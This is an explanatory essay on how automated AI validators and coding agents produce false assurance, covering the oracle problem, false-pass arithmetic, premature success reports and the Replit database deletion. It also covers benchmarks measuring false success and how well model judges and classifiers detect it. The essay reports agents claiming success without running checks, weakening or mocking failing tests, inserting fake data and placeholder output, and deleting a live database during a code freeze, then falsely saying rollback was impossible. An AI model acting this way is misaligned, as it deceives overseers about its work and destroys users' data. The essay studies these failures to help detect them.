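# False assurance from automated validation agents: premature success reports, redundant checks and human review

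## What a validator's pass does and does not tell you

Automated validation means letting software decide whether a piece of work is acceptable. Programmers have done this with test suites for decades. In the newer arrangement, an AI agent (a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop) writes a change, and the same agent or a second one decides whether the change works. Teams adopt this arrangement partly because people cannot keep up with reviewing changes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per change rose 91% in teams with high AI adoption. False assurance occurs when the automated verdict is positive but the work is broken, so the defect ships with a record that it was checked.

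Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for any refund above $500. It asks a coding agent to change how its shop pays refunds, and the agent's new code lets large refunds through without approval. A second agent then runs the tests, reads the change and reports "all checks pass". That report is true, but the tests cover only a handful of ordinary refunds, and none of them tries a $600 refund without approval. This example is adapted from one in Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It*, where a single agent writes both the code and its tests.

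The agent that rewrote the refund code is the *generator*, the agent or person that produced the work. The second agent is the *validator*, whatever issues the verdict on the work. The approval rule is the *oracle*, the source of truth about the correct result, which may be a specification, a reference output or a user's judgement. The defect survived because the validator based its verdict on tests that left out the approval rule, so nothing connected the validator to the oracle.

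Obtaining an oracle is often the hard part, and software testers call this the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, checking the result requires knowing that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Anyone can look that rule up, but for most real programs nobody has the answers in advance. Mughal and Bilal advise asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. A written rule is much stronger support than the existing code, since a check built from the code accepts whatever the code currently does, including its bugs. "An AI judged it" is not an adequate answer, because it leaves open whether the model relied on a specification, a person's criteria or its own memory. Just over half of the studies in their review describe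 oracles that reach a verdict without any specification.

Agents tend to rely on the code they are shown even when told to judge by the written requirement. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a written requirement and a piece of code, and asked for checks that would accept any code that met the requirement and reject any code that broke it. On 100 of the tasks, they then replaced the code with a version that broke the requirement, but the instructions still named the requirement as the standard. The share of tasks on which an agent's checks judged every version correctly fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and the checks now rejected the correct code on 12 to 41% of tasks. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) found that models given only the business requirements, without the source code, wrote oracles that agreed more closely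 with the requirements than with the program.

### What each kind of validator observes

A test runner executes code on inputs someone chose and compares the results with expected values someone wrote. This shows how the code actually behaves, which reading the code cannot do, but it covers only the behaviour that the tests exercise. A small program usually then parses the test log to produce the verdict, and that program can be wrong. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excluded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because its log parser counted skipped tests as passes.

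A model acting as judge reads a change, an output or a transcript and returns a score or a verdict. It runs nothing, so it has only text to judge. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a booking agent whose transcript can end by saying the flight is booked, when the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. A judge's score also comes without a known error rate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) points out that such scores can be informative but still carry no guarantee when a team uses them to decide what to accept or reject.

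In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, three models of the Claude 5.5 family reviewed proposed code changes. They received the text of the reported issue and a copy of the repository with the change applied. They could open files, run shell commands and write tests, but could not see the official fix or the scoring tests. A reviewing agent of this kind sees only what it looks at, which may be very little. At the lowest effort setting, the strongest model, Opus, accepted 18 of the 90 changes without any reasoning before the verdict, and 6 of those 18 were wrong. Across all three models, every review that skipped the reasoning ended in a pass.

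In a self-check, the generator judges its own work. According to *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the agent can draw on its own commands, their outputs and the current state of its files. It also relies on its own reading of the task, so an agent that missed the approval rule will neither write code for it nor test it. Yin and colleagues saw the same problem when agents wrote and tested validators. Mistakes survived because the agents tested the validators on solutions that shared the mistaken assumption.

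### Four outcomes, two of them errors

A verdict of accept or reject has four possible outcomes. The validator can accept working code (a correct pass), reject broken code (a correct rejection), accept defective work (a *false pass*, as in the refund case) or reject correct work (a *false rejection*). In the literature, "false positive" can mean either error. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses the term for wrong code that passes the tests, while *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with AI agents, uses it for an unfounded objection to sound work.

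Some validators err mainly by rejecting valid work (false rejections), and others by passing invalid work (false passes). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the automated graders that developers use in training models, reports a rule-based checker of mathematics answers with 10.4% false rejections and no false passes. All 19 models that Yin and colleagues asked to write validators were better at rejecting invalid work (79 to 96% of it) than at accepting valid work (21 to 70%). In Shen and colleagues' study, code reviewers erred the other way, accepting 45 to 78% of the wrong changes and rejecting 6 to 20% of the correct ones, depending on model and effort. Neither rate means much alone, because a validator can avoid false rejections by accepting everything, as Sadhuka and colleagues note, or avoid false passes by rejecting everything.

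The team is also likely to notice a false rejection much sooner than a false pass. A false rejection blocks someone who has working code and can rerun the check, show that it is wrong and complain, usually the same day. After a false pass, the refund change merges and ordinary refunds work. The first sign of trouble comes when someone notices an unapproved $2,000 payment and compares it with the rule, perhaps months later and with no reason to connect it to that verdict. *Theorist Toolbox* draws the same contrast from experience, noting that a person has to sort through the verifier's unfounded objections, whereas an error that the generator and the verifier share would go undetected.

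False rejections can also go unreported when the generator is an agent in an automatic loop, because the agent may respond by rewriting code that was already correct.

### How much of the passed work is defective

What a team needs to know is how much of the work that carries a pass is broken. Three quantities determine it. Let p be the share of incoming work that is defective, a the false-pass rate (the share of defective work that the validator accepts), and t the share of correct work that it accepts. Out of N changes, p·N are defective, and the validator passes p·a·N of them. The remaining (1 − p)·N are correct, and (1 − p)·t·N of those pass. Divide the false passes by all the passes and N cancels:

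share of passed work that is defective = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·t)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are defective, and a validator passes 30% of the defective changes and 95% of the correct ones.

| Illustrative figures | Defective | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 (false passes) | 760 (correct passes) | 820 |
| Rejected | 140 (correct rejections) | 40 (false rejections) | 180 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

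Of the 820 changes that pass, 60 (7.3%) are defective. The 30% miss rate is a reasonable assumption. In Zhong and colleagues' study, checks written by agents missed the violation on 18 to 35% of tasks, although these violations were hard to catch because the benchmark kept only those that the project's original tests had missed. The assumption that 95% of correct changes pass is more generous than their results, since the same checks rejected correct code on 15 to 27% of tasks.

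At first the team sees only the right-hand column. Investigating the 180 rejections will show that 140 of those changes were defective and 40 were correct, but ordinary work doesn't reveal which of the 820 passed changes are defective. A team that tunes its validator by the complaints it receives is therefore using only the 40 wrongly rejected changes. Suppose it loosens the validator until 99% of correct changes pass, and the false-pass rate rises to 40% as a result (again, illustrative figures). Complaints fall from 40 to 8, but false passes rise from 60 to 80, and 9.2% of the passed changes are now defective.

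If the original validator checks work from a better generator, with 50 defective changes in the 1,000, it passes 15 of them and about 902 of the 950 correct ones. The defective share of passed work drops to about 1.6%. In terms of odds, a pass multiplies the odds that a change is defective by a/t, here 0.30/0.95, or roughly a third. That factor depends on the validator, but the odds it multiplies depend on the generator, so a pass from the same validator means something different when the generator changes.

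Measured rates give less comfort than the illustration. For Opus at high effort, the best of the settings that Shen and colleagues tried, the factor is about a half. If 16.7% of incoming changes are wrong, 83.3% are correct with no reviewer at all, and 91.2% of those that Opus accepts are correct. If half the incoming changes are wrong, the figure for accepted changes is 67.5%. These numbers may be too harsh on the reviewer, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the reported issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. (Two of the three authors work at a company whose own product puts such a reviewer in front of every code push, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.)

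Older data also show this dependence on the generator. Stroebl and colleagues took solutions by 2024 models that had passed the standard tests of two programming benchmarks and ran them against much larger hidden test sets. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that turned out to be wrong. In a more favourable case, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that only 4 of 216 patches that had passed its tests, or 1.85%, failed a fuller set. It suggests this is because debugging starts from a nearly correct program, which leaves less room for error. The paper calls the 1.85% a false-positive rate, but it is a share of *passed* work, the left-hand side of the formula, so it isn't directly comparable with a false-pass rate such as the 30% above.

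Sending rejected work back for another attempt does not reduce the share of passed changes that are defective. If every new attempt has the same chances as the first, all 1,000 changes in the first example eventually pass, and about 73 of them are defective, the same 7.3% as before. This is Stroebl and colleagues' central argument against retrying until the tests pass. They add that the share is worse in practice, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and wrong solutions to hard tasks pass more often.

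The discussion so far treats a as a single number, but it is an average over kinds of defect, and for some kinds it is 1. A class of defects that a validator never catches, however often it runs, is a *blind spot*. The missing approval in the refund code is a blind spot for its test suite. *Checking the Checkers* describes another, in an answer checker that accepted results wrong by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A pass gives no assurance that defects in a blind spot are absent. Whether a defect is caught can depend on a single check. In Anthropic's sketch of a grader for a customer-support agent, one check confirms that the system processed the refund, and an unapproved refund would pass it. Only a separate check, which caps the amount at $100, would reject that refund. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a passing patch as "a hypothesis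 about correctness", whose strength depends on the range of plausible wrong behaviour that the tests can reject.

### How a pass can be worse than no check

In the arithmetic so far, a validator with a/t below 1 always helps, if only a little, as long as people keep working as they did before it was added. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a person used to read all 1,000 changes and caught 80% of the 200 defects, so 40 shipped. The team then adds the validator and repairs what it rejects, and the person stops reading changes that pass. The validator catches 140 of the defects, but the 60 it wrongly passes now ship, which is 50% more than before. If the person had kept reading and missed a fifth of those 60, only 12 would have shipped.

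If the validator fully replaces the reader, more defects get through whenever its false-pass rate is higher than the share of defects the reader would have missed. If the reader still checks some of the passed changes, the team can tolerate a higher false-pass rate. With these figures, and assuming the reader's misses are independent of the validator's, more defects get through than with the reader alone once the reader skips more than about 58% of the passed changes.

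Skipping a full check can be a reasonable choice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts by another AI, stating that checking every line would take 27 minutes and that an error that escaped would lose 10 hours. With those figures, a full check saves time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews, and it switched to checking everything somewhere between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. By the same calculation, a full check is worthwhile for the passed work of the first generator above (7.3% defective) but wastes time on that of the second (1.6%). The harm comes when a team using the first generator trusts "all checks pass" as much as it could with the second.

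The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people really drop their checks through the mechanism described here. Evidence on that has to come from other studies, such as *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which found that approvals of agent-written code rose by 14.5 points as reviewers gained experience. The outcome is not inevitable. In the model of *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), automated checks displace human skill only if making the checks more precise reduces what additional skill contributes. Automated checks and human reviewers can complement each other when they catch different defects. For example, a reviewer who no longer has to test ordinary refunds may have time to test a $600 one.

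## How a success report comes to be issued too early

Many premature success reports are false, unlike the second agent's report of "all checks pass" in the refund example. An agent produces its closing message the way it produces any other text, as a plausible continuation of what came before, so it can report success without having run a check. A *false success* is an agent's claim to have completed a task that it did not complete. If a team treats that claim as a verdict, the agent has acted as its own validator and the false success becomes a false pass.

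A success report is reliable only if the change has reached the files, a check has run on those files in realistic conditions, and the check tests whether the requirement is met. Any of these steps can fail, and the closing message may read the same whichever one does.

### What annotated traces contain

Some of the most detailed evidence concerns systems in which several agents split a job, for example with one planning and others writing or testing code. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures in such systems. Starting without a list of failure types, six experts read 150 traces, which are full logs of what the agents wrote and did, and added types until they found no new ones. Three annotators then independently labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, repeating the process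 with new traces until they had covered 15. In the final rounds their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems, and its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77.

MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups. One group, task verification, accounts for 23.5% of failures: 6.2% are premature termination, 8.2% missing or incomplete verification, and 9.1% incorrect verification. The percentages for all 14 types add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found, not of runs. Some verification failures are not false passes. In one example of incorrect verification, an agent calculated that a painter needed 14 more hours, then objected to a nonexistent error in another agent's correct answer of 49 and kept its own. Agents also failed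 to recognise when a task was finished, which accounts for 12.4% of failures, twice the share of premature termination.

The models are mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most date from 2024 and early 2025, so the proportions may well differ for current agents. The individual traces are still useful because they record the step at which a check went wrong.

### The check never ran

In one of these traces, agents were fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent responsible for running code returned test output and said it was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the tests had passed.

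An agent can also report a change that it never made. During a repair to the web framework Flask, an editing agent reported that it had successfully modified a method, but the file was unchanged. The error was found only because another agent ran a test, which failed because the method did not recognise the new parameter. Faros AI's *Why AI coding agents actually fail (it's not the model)* describes the same fault, an edit that "never landed" in a loop where nothing made the agent check. Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, destroyed a user's files while reorganising them, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*. An analysis in the AI Incident Database found that this agent had also failed to confirm that its command to create a folder had worked.

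Some agents stop before they reach a check. Anthropic reports, in a 2026 account of building whole applications with agents, that some models start wrapping up as they near what they treat as the limit on how much text they can take in. This tendency was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5. Long projects also run over several sessions, each with no memory of the last. In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode summarises an earlier Anthropic post in which an agent in a later session finds work already in place and wrongly declares the whole project finished.

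Sometimes a run is marked complete even though the agent never claimed success. The program that runs an agent, known as its harness, decides when a run is over, and it may treat any reply that uses no tools as the end. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, lists runs from February 2026 that were marked complete after the model replied "I'll do it" and used no tools.

In all of these cases, the log lacks a command that ran the check, and its output, between the last edit and the claim of success. Without them the claim has no support, however detailed it is. This can happen even when the agent has everything it needs to check its work. In *The Show Is Happening Right Now and Nothing Works*, Meiklejohn (2026) had given Claude access to an app's production database, logs and every endpoint, but found that it still tended to read the code instead of running it. When it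 did send a request to the live service, the response exposed the bug.

### The check ran on a different version or in a different environment

A test result applies only to the code that was tested and the machine that ran the test. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two cases in which an agent working on a social network for live music overlooked this. In the first, the agent claimed that the tests had passed locally, but the latest run was an old one from a different branch (a parallel copy of the code). In the second, the tests passed on the server, but against an outdated copy of the main code, and the change failed when it was combined with the current version.

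The test environment can differ from production even when the code is the same. One feature of the app was supposed to mark a show as live once its start time had passed. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) explains that the production system ran on a minimal version of Linux without timezone files. Every 60 seconds the feature went through all the shows, failed to work out the local time for any of them, and skipped them all without logging an error. A test on a machine that has the timezone files cannot reveal this fault.

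An agent can also change the environment partway through testing. In one trace from Cemri and colleagues, an agent testing a fix to the machine-learning library scikit-learn hit an installation error, so it uninstalled the library and installed the published version. Cemri and colleagues classify this trace as lost conversation history, but there seems to be a second risk, because the published version lacks the fix and any test that loads it tests the wrong code.

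The evidence that a success report came too early is a mismatch between records: a test run older than the latest commit, a result from another branch, or an install command run after the last edit. Part of the checking is easy to automate. Meiklejohn added one script that blocks an upload unless the tests ran after the latest commit, and another that blocks it if the branch has fallen behind the main code.

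### The check stopped at "it compiles" or at the ordinary case

Many of the verifiers that Cemri and colleagues examined made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, although they had been prompted to verify thoroughly. Their example is a chess program from ChatDev, a system whose agents act as the staff of a software company. The program compiled and went through the system's review phases, but it had bugs when it ran because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess.

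A second chess program, from a system called MetaGPT, came with tests. The code quoted in the paper has movement rules for pawns only, followed by the comment "Add more piece logic here". The tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each check only that the program accepts one legal move, so a program that accepted every move would pass all five. When the researchers added a step to ChatDev that checked each program against its overall goal, task success rose by 15.6% on a set of 30 small programs.

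A large test suite can have the same weakness. Meiklejohn's agent redesigned part of the app in spring 2026, and the test run ended with 543 passes and no failures. The screenshots also looked fine. But on the deployed site, the banner at the top of the page was a solid black rectangle and the cards on the index page did not respond to clicks. Anyone who tapped the page once would have noticed. Cheesecake Labs' *Harness Engineering* gives a smaller but similar example, in which an agent sends one request to a service, gets the standard success code back, and calls the integration finished.

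Meiklejohn also keeps a log of notable agent failures. Over two weeks it grew by 56 entries, and in 27 of them the agent had claimed that something worked and the user found that it did not. The share stayed close to half in both weeks, even though Meiklejohn added 52 guardrails over the same period. The log covers only failures in one project, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make false claims. Studies that measure this rate check the claim against the state of the system.

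A check probably stopped early if no test checks for a refusal or an error from the program, or if "build succeeded" is the only evidence in the log.

### A failing test was weakened, skipped or replaced

A failing test stands between an agent and a finished task, and changing the test is often easier than fixing the code. The agent can loosen the expected value, mark the test as skipped, or insert a *mock*, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. Mocks have proper uses, since nobody wants a test run to charge real credit cards. But a pass then gives no information about the part that the mock replaced. (Agents can also leave the tests alone and write code that satisfies them without doing the task, which is a problem with the tests themselves.)

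In a mild case from the scikit-learn trace, the bug report's example code needed LightGBM, a library missing from the test environment. The agent rewrote the example to use a scikit-learn model instead. The change may have been harmless for this bug, but a pass would no longer have shown that the reported example worked.

Stand-ins can also end up in the product. DAPLab, a lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with the November 2025 versions of five coding tools. In January 2026 it published nine patterns drawn from the hundreds of failures it had recorded. Three bear on false success, and two of those involve failures that the application hides from its user. In DAPLab's example, a journal app has a button that should produce an AI summary of the day's entry. The agent had put in a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so the call failed and the user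 saw a prewritten sentence that began "Today was a good day". In another version, the code caught the error and wrote it to a developer console, while the user's screen stayed on "Generating…". A test that checks only whether some text appears would accept the prewritten sentence. DAPLab gives no frequencies, so its patterns show that these failures happen but not how often.

The list of changed files is the best place to look for warning signs of a premature success report. These signs are test files edited in the same change as the code they test, a rising count of skipped tests, placeholder keys, and error handlers that return a default value.

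### The same misreading produced both the code and the tests

When an agent tests its own code, a misread requirement affects the tests too, as with the missed approval rule. DAPLab's third relevant pattern is another example. A shop takes 10% off orders over $40, but the agent writes code that takes 10% off each *item* over $40. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent tests an order of one $50 item. Both readings give $5 off, so the test passes. An order of three $15 items totals $45 and should get $4.50 off, but the code gives no discount. Even if the agent tested this second order, it would record $45 as the correct price.

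An agent can run its code successfully and still report a wrong answer. One problem in the MAST collection gave prices for an aquarium and its contents, except for the fish, where it gave only their number, 20. The agent wrote a program that entered the fish at $20, ran it, and reported a total of $43. The run confirmed only that the addition was right. Omdena, a company that builds AI systems, similarly says that an assistant's tests cover the cases it anticipated, while the bug occurs in a boundary case, such as a time zone or a rare state.

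This pattern is the hardest to see because the code, the tests and the report all agree. To detect it, a reader has to take an expected value from the tests and look for the sentence in the requirement that justifies it.

### The question was too general to expose the fault

A reviewer can also have the knowledge it needs and not use it. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* (March 2026) describes an experiment in which five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote code for ten situations that commonly cause failures in production. Each model then reviewed its own code in the same session. Over more than 3,000 trials, plain review caught the critical deployment failures 13% of the time. When asked directly what could break, the models identified the failure every time.

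One task involved a function that retries a failed request after waiting one second, then two, then four. Because every client waits the same time, thousands of clients retry at the same moments and overload a recovering service. The usual fix is to add some randomness to the waits. When asked only to review the code, the models identified the problem in 4 to 63% of trials, depending on the model. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called the function at once, they explained the failure and recommended the fix.

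A second task was a scheduler, which runs jobs such as sending a daily email. If a company runs two copies of the service, both will send the email. In plain review, four of the five models never mentioned this, and the fifth mentioned it in 8% of trials. The third example is worse, because the review praised the code for reading a database table row by row when it actually loaded the whole table into memory before writing it to a file.

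These numbers call for caution because *The Bug That Shipped* (KatanaLarp, 2026) is the unreviewed work of one pseudonymous author, although the author says that the prompts, responses and evaluation scripts are public. The 100% figure is also less impressive than it looks, since a question about 1,000 simultaneous clients comes close to naming the fault. It is good evidence that the models have the knowledge, but someone still has to think of the question, and the author concedes that a developer who could do that would probably have spotted the fault anyway. The post also doesn't measure how often such pointed questions raise false alarms. Some of the faults matter only at a certain scale, and the author grants that a side project with ten users would never encounter them.

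A possible remedy is to include the number of users, the number of running copies and the size of the tables in the review request. The team knows these facts but the code does not contain them, and they give the validator something specific to check.

An evaluating agent can find a specific problem and still approve the work. In Anthropic's early runs, the evaluator did this after deciding that legitimate problems were not serious. Anthropic had the generator and the evaluator agree on testable criteria before any coding began, including 27 for one stage, and failed a stage if any of its grades fell below a fixed threshold. Anthropic still had to adjust the evaluator's prompt over several rounds before its judgements were reasonable.

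The signs of a premature success report are a request for "any concerns" and a reply that either approves the code without mentioning load, multiple copies or data size, or lists problems and approves the code anyway.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it daily. On 17 July he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and "lying about our unit test", according to TechTarget. The next day he announced that it had deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

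The agent reported that the unit tests had passed. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Lemkin as saying that he learned they had not when batch processing failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. The claim about the tests rests on his account, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

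The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, although the passage it quotes refers to the development environment and the lost data was in production.

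When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had panicked at empty query results and "destroyed months of work in seconds". Press reports repeated this as an admission, but nobody has established that anything like panic caused the deletion. The explanation is generated text from the same system whose statement about the rollback had just proved false. The claim about "months of work" is also doubtful, because Lemkin recovered the data and, by TechTarget's dates, his experiment was only in its second week.

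The claim about the rollback was a false report of failure, so a bias towards good news cannot explain everything here. According to Fortune, Lemkin guessed that the agent either made the answer up or lacked information about the recovery options. Either way, trying the rollback was the way to find out. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

### Visible signs of each pattern

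| Pattern | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| The check never ran | The log has no test command or output between the last edit and the claim |
| Wrong version or environment | The test run is older than the latest commit or comes from another branch; the log has an install command after the last edit |
| Stopped at "it compiles" or the ordinary case | A successful build is the only evidence; no test expects a refusal or an error |
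| Test weakened, skipped or replaced | The change edits its own tests; more tests are skipped; errors lead to default values |
| Same misreading in code and tests | Nobody can trace the expected values to a sentence in the requirement |
| Question too general | The request asks for "any concerns"; the reply ignores scale and deployment, or lists problems and approves anyway |

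## Checking a completion claim against the state of the system

Warning signs in a log show that a claim lacks support, but to find out whether the claim is true, someone has to look at the system it describes. The first step is to identify what would be observable if the claim were true, such as a row in a database, a file, the exit code a program returns when it ends, or the line of code that calls a new function. A person or program other than the claimant should then check for it, and the verdict should be recorded as "pass", "fail" or "not checked".

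If a generator claims that refunds above $500 now need a manager's approval, a reviewer can check by submitting a $600 refund without approval in a test copy of the shop, then reading the payments table. If the claim is true, the table shows no new payment and the refund is waiting for a manager. A script or another agent can read the table, provided that the agent queries the database itself and doesn't rely on the generator's summary. The same rule applies to validators. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) argues that an agent's declaration that its own fix has passed still needs independent checking.

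| Claim (illustrative) | What to observe |
|---|---|
| "I have refunded the order" | A payment row with that order number and that amount |
| "I have saved the report" | A non-empty file, created after the run began |
| "The tests pass" | Exit code 0 from a test run that the checker starts on the latest commit |
| "Large refunds now go through the approval step" | A call to the approval function in the refund code, and a $600 test refund that stays on hold |

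A check on a completion claim has to test the claim's details. *Phantom Merge* (2026) studies agents that pick one item and tell the user about another. Checking only that an order exists would miss this mismatch, but comparing the item in the agent's message with the item in the order would catch it.

The third verdict matters because some claims will go unchecked, for lack of time or access. Suppose a checker reads the state behind 60 of 100 claims and finds 3 of them false. If the record allows only "pass" and "fail", the other 40 will probably be recorded as passes, for a total of 97, even though the checker confirmed only 57.

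### How often claims and state disagree

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success on two benchmarks that score agents by the state in which they leave the system. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. According to *Counsel* (2026), the predecessor of tau2-bench, tau-bench, scores agents with a program that compares the final database with a known goal state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a price.

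Advani took 9,876 runs from the public tau2-bench leaderboard, covering eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for phrases counted as claims of completion (such as "successfully" or "has been") or as admissions of failure (such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human"). A failed run with only a claim was a false success (616 runs), and one with only an admission was an honest failure (753). The 361 runs with both or neither were ambiguous. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 runs from the two clear groups.

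In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, and separate tests check the state of the apps, so labelling a run doesn't require interpreting the agent's language. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail". The other two wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs in which they reported a status, so their reports are useless as evidence. In the remaining sample, agents reported a status in 1,879 failed runs and wrote "success" in 1,425 of them.

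| Setting | Failures examined | False success as a share of those failures | False success as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 895 | 47–48% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two designs | 1,879 | 75.8% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from Advani's counts. It differs so much from the column before it because that column gives shares of *failures*. An airline agent that falsely claims success in 45% of its failures does so in about a tenth of its runs, because most of its runs succeed.

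Someone who receives a success report also needs to know what share of such reports are false. This is the same measure as the defective share of passed work, with the agent acting as its own validator. In AppWorld, 1,425 of 2,014 success reports were false, or 71%. For tau2-bench the share was about 7%, assuming that every successful run ended with a claim of success. The 71% shouldn't be applied to current agents, because the AppWorld runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are now old models.

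The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. On tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. In the Qwen runs that Advani inspected, the reasoning contained arguments for why the action should have worked but no check of whether it had. In AppWorld, the share was 88% on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. In a typical false success, the agent made mostly requests that read data and none that changed anything, then reported that it was done. A team can look for that pattern in its own logs, at least when the task requires a change.

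A state check can be wrong too. *ReIn* (2026) found noisy annotations in the original tau-bench, and an agent that acts correctly will fail the check if the goal state is wrong. An agent can also reach the right final state by the wrong procedure. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27 to 78% of the successes reported on tau-bench involved procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check. In the refund example, the checker therefore has to look for the approval as well as the payment row.

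### Why model judges missed false successes

Many teams use a model as a judge to monitor their agents. Advani tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, with five versions of the instructions. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The highest score with any instructions was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, but Sonnet still scored only 0.632.

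Advani's explanation is that the judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A failure is easier to recognise when the agent admits it, so some of that gap is to be expected. Advani also tried removing the closing message, which should have helped more if such language were the main problem. Sonnet's score rose only from 0.576 to 0.640, and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly.

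The judges' poor result on AppWorld, a best AUROC of 0.54, is weaker evidence than it appears. The test set had 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no real successes. The correct answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was therefore always "no", so a judge that correctly gave that answer every time, with the same confidence, would score 0.5.

The tau2-bench result is better evidence, although four of the five judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) are older models. The newest, Sonnet 4.5, performed best, so a current judge might do better, but it would still have only the transcript as evidence.

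### What simple text classifiers can do

Advani also trained simple classifiers on runs whose outcomes were known. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which counts are associated with false success. They classify a run in about a millisecond, while a judge takes about four seconds. On tasks not in the training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83.

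Advani then supposed that people would review the most suspicious 10% of runs. The classifier's selection contained 72% of the false successes, and the best judge's only 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. If 70 of 1,000 runs were false successes (an illustrative figure close to the rate in the study), reviewers would open 100 runs, find about 50 false successes and miss about 20.

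However, comparing 72% with 13% understates the judge's performance. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's test. At that rate, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. The judge's 13% is over half of that maximum.

The 72% also seems to come from a test on familiar tasks. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 when the training and test runs could share tasks. If its scores follow a bell curve, it would find about 72% of false successes at this flagging rate with an AUROC of 0.94, but only about 46% with an AUROC of 0.83. The classifier still outperforms the judge, 0.83 to 0.64, though it had learned from labelled runs on the same benchmark and the judge had not.

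The classifiers transferred poorly between domains, scoring 0.69 at best when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. One type of classifier reached 0.79 to 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, but a team can get those labels only by checking the state. On AppWorld a classifier reached 0.95, but the task was to separate false successes from honest failures, which the agents' own status field already does. A classifier is therefore useful mainly for choosing which runs to check first when a team can't check them all. Advani likewise recommends using a classifier to sort runs and checking the system's state directly when the stakes are high.

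### Does a second party that can see the state help?

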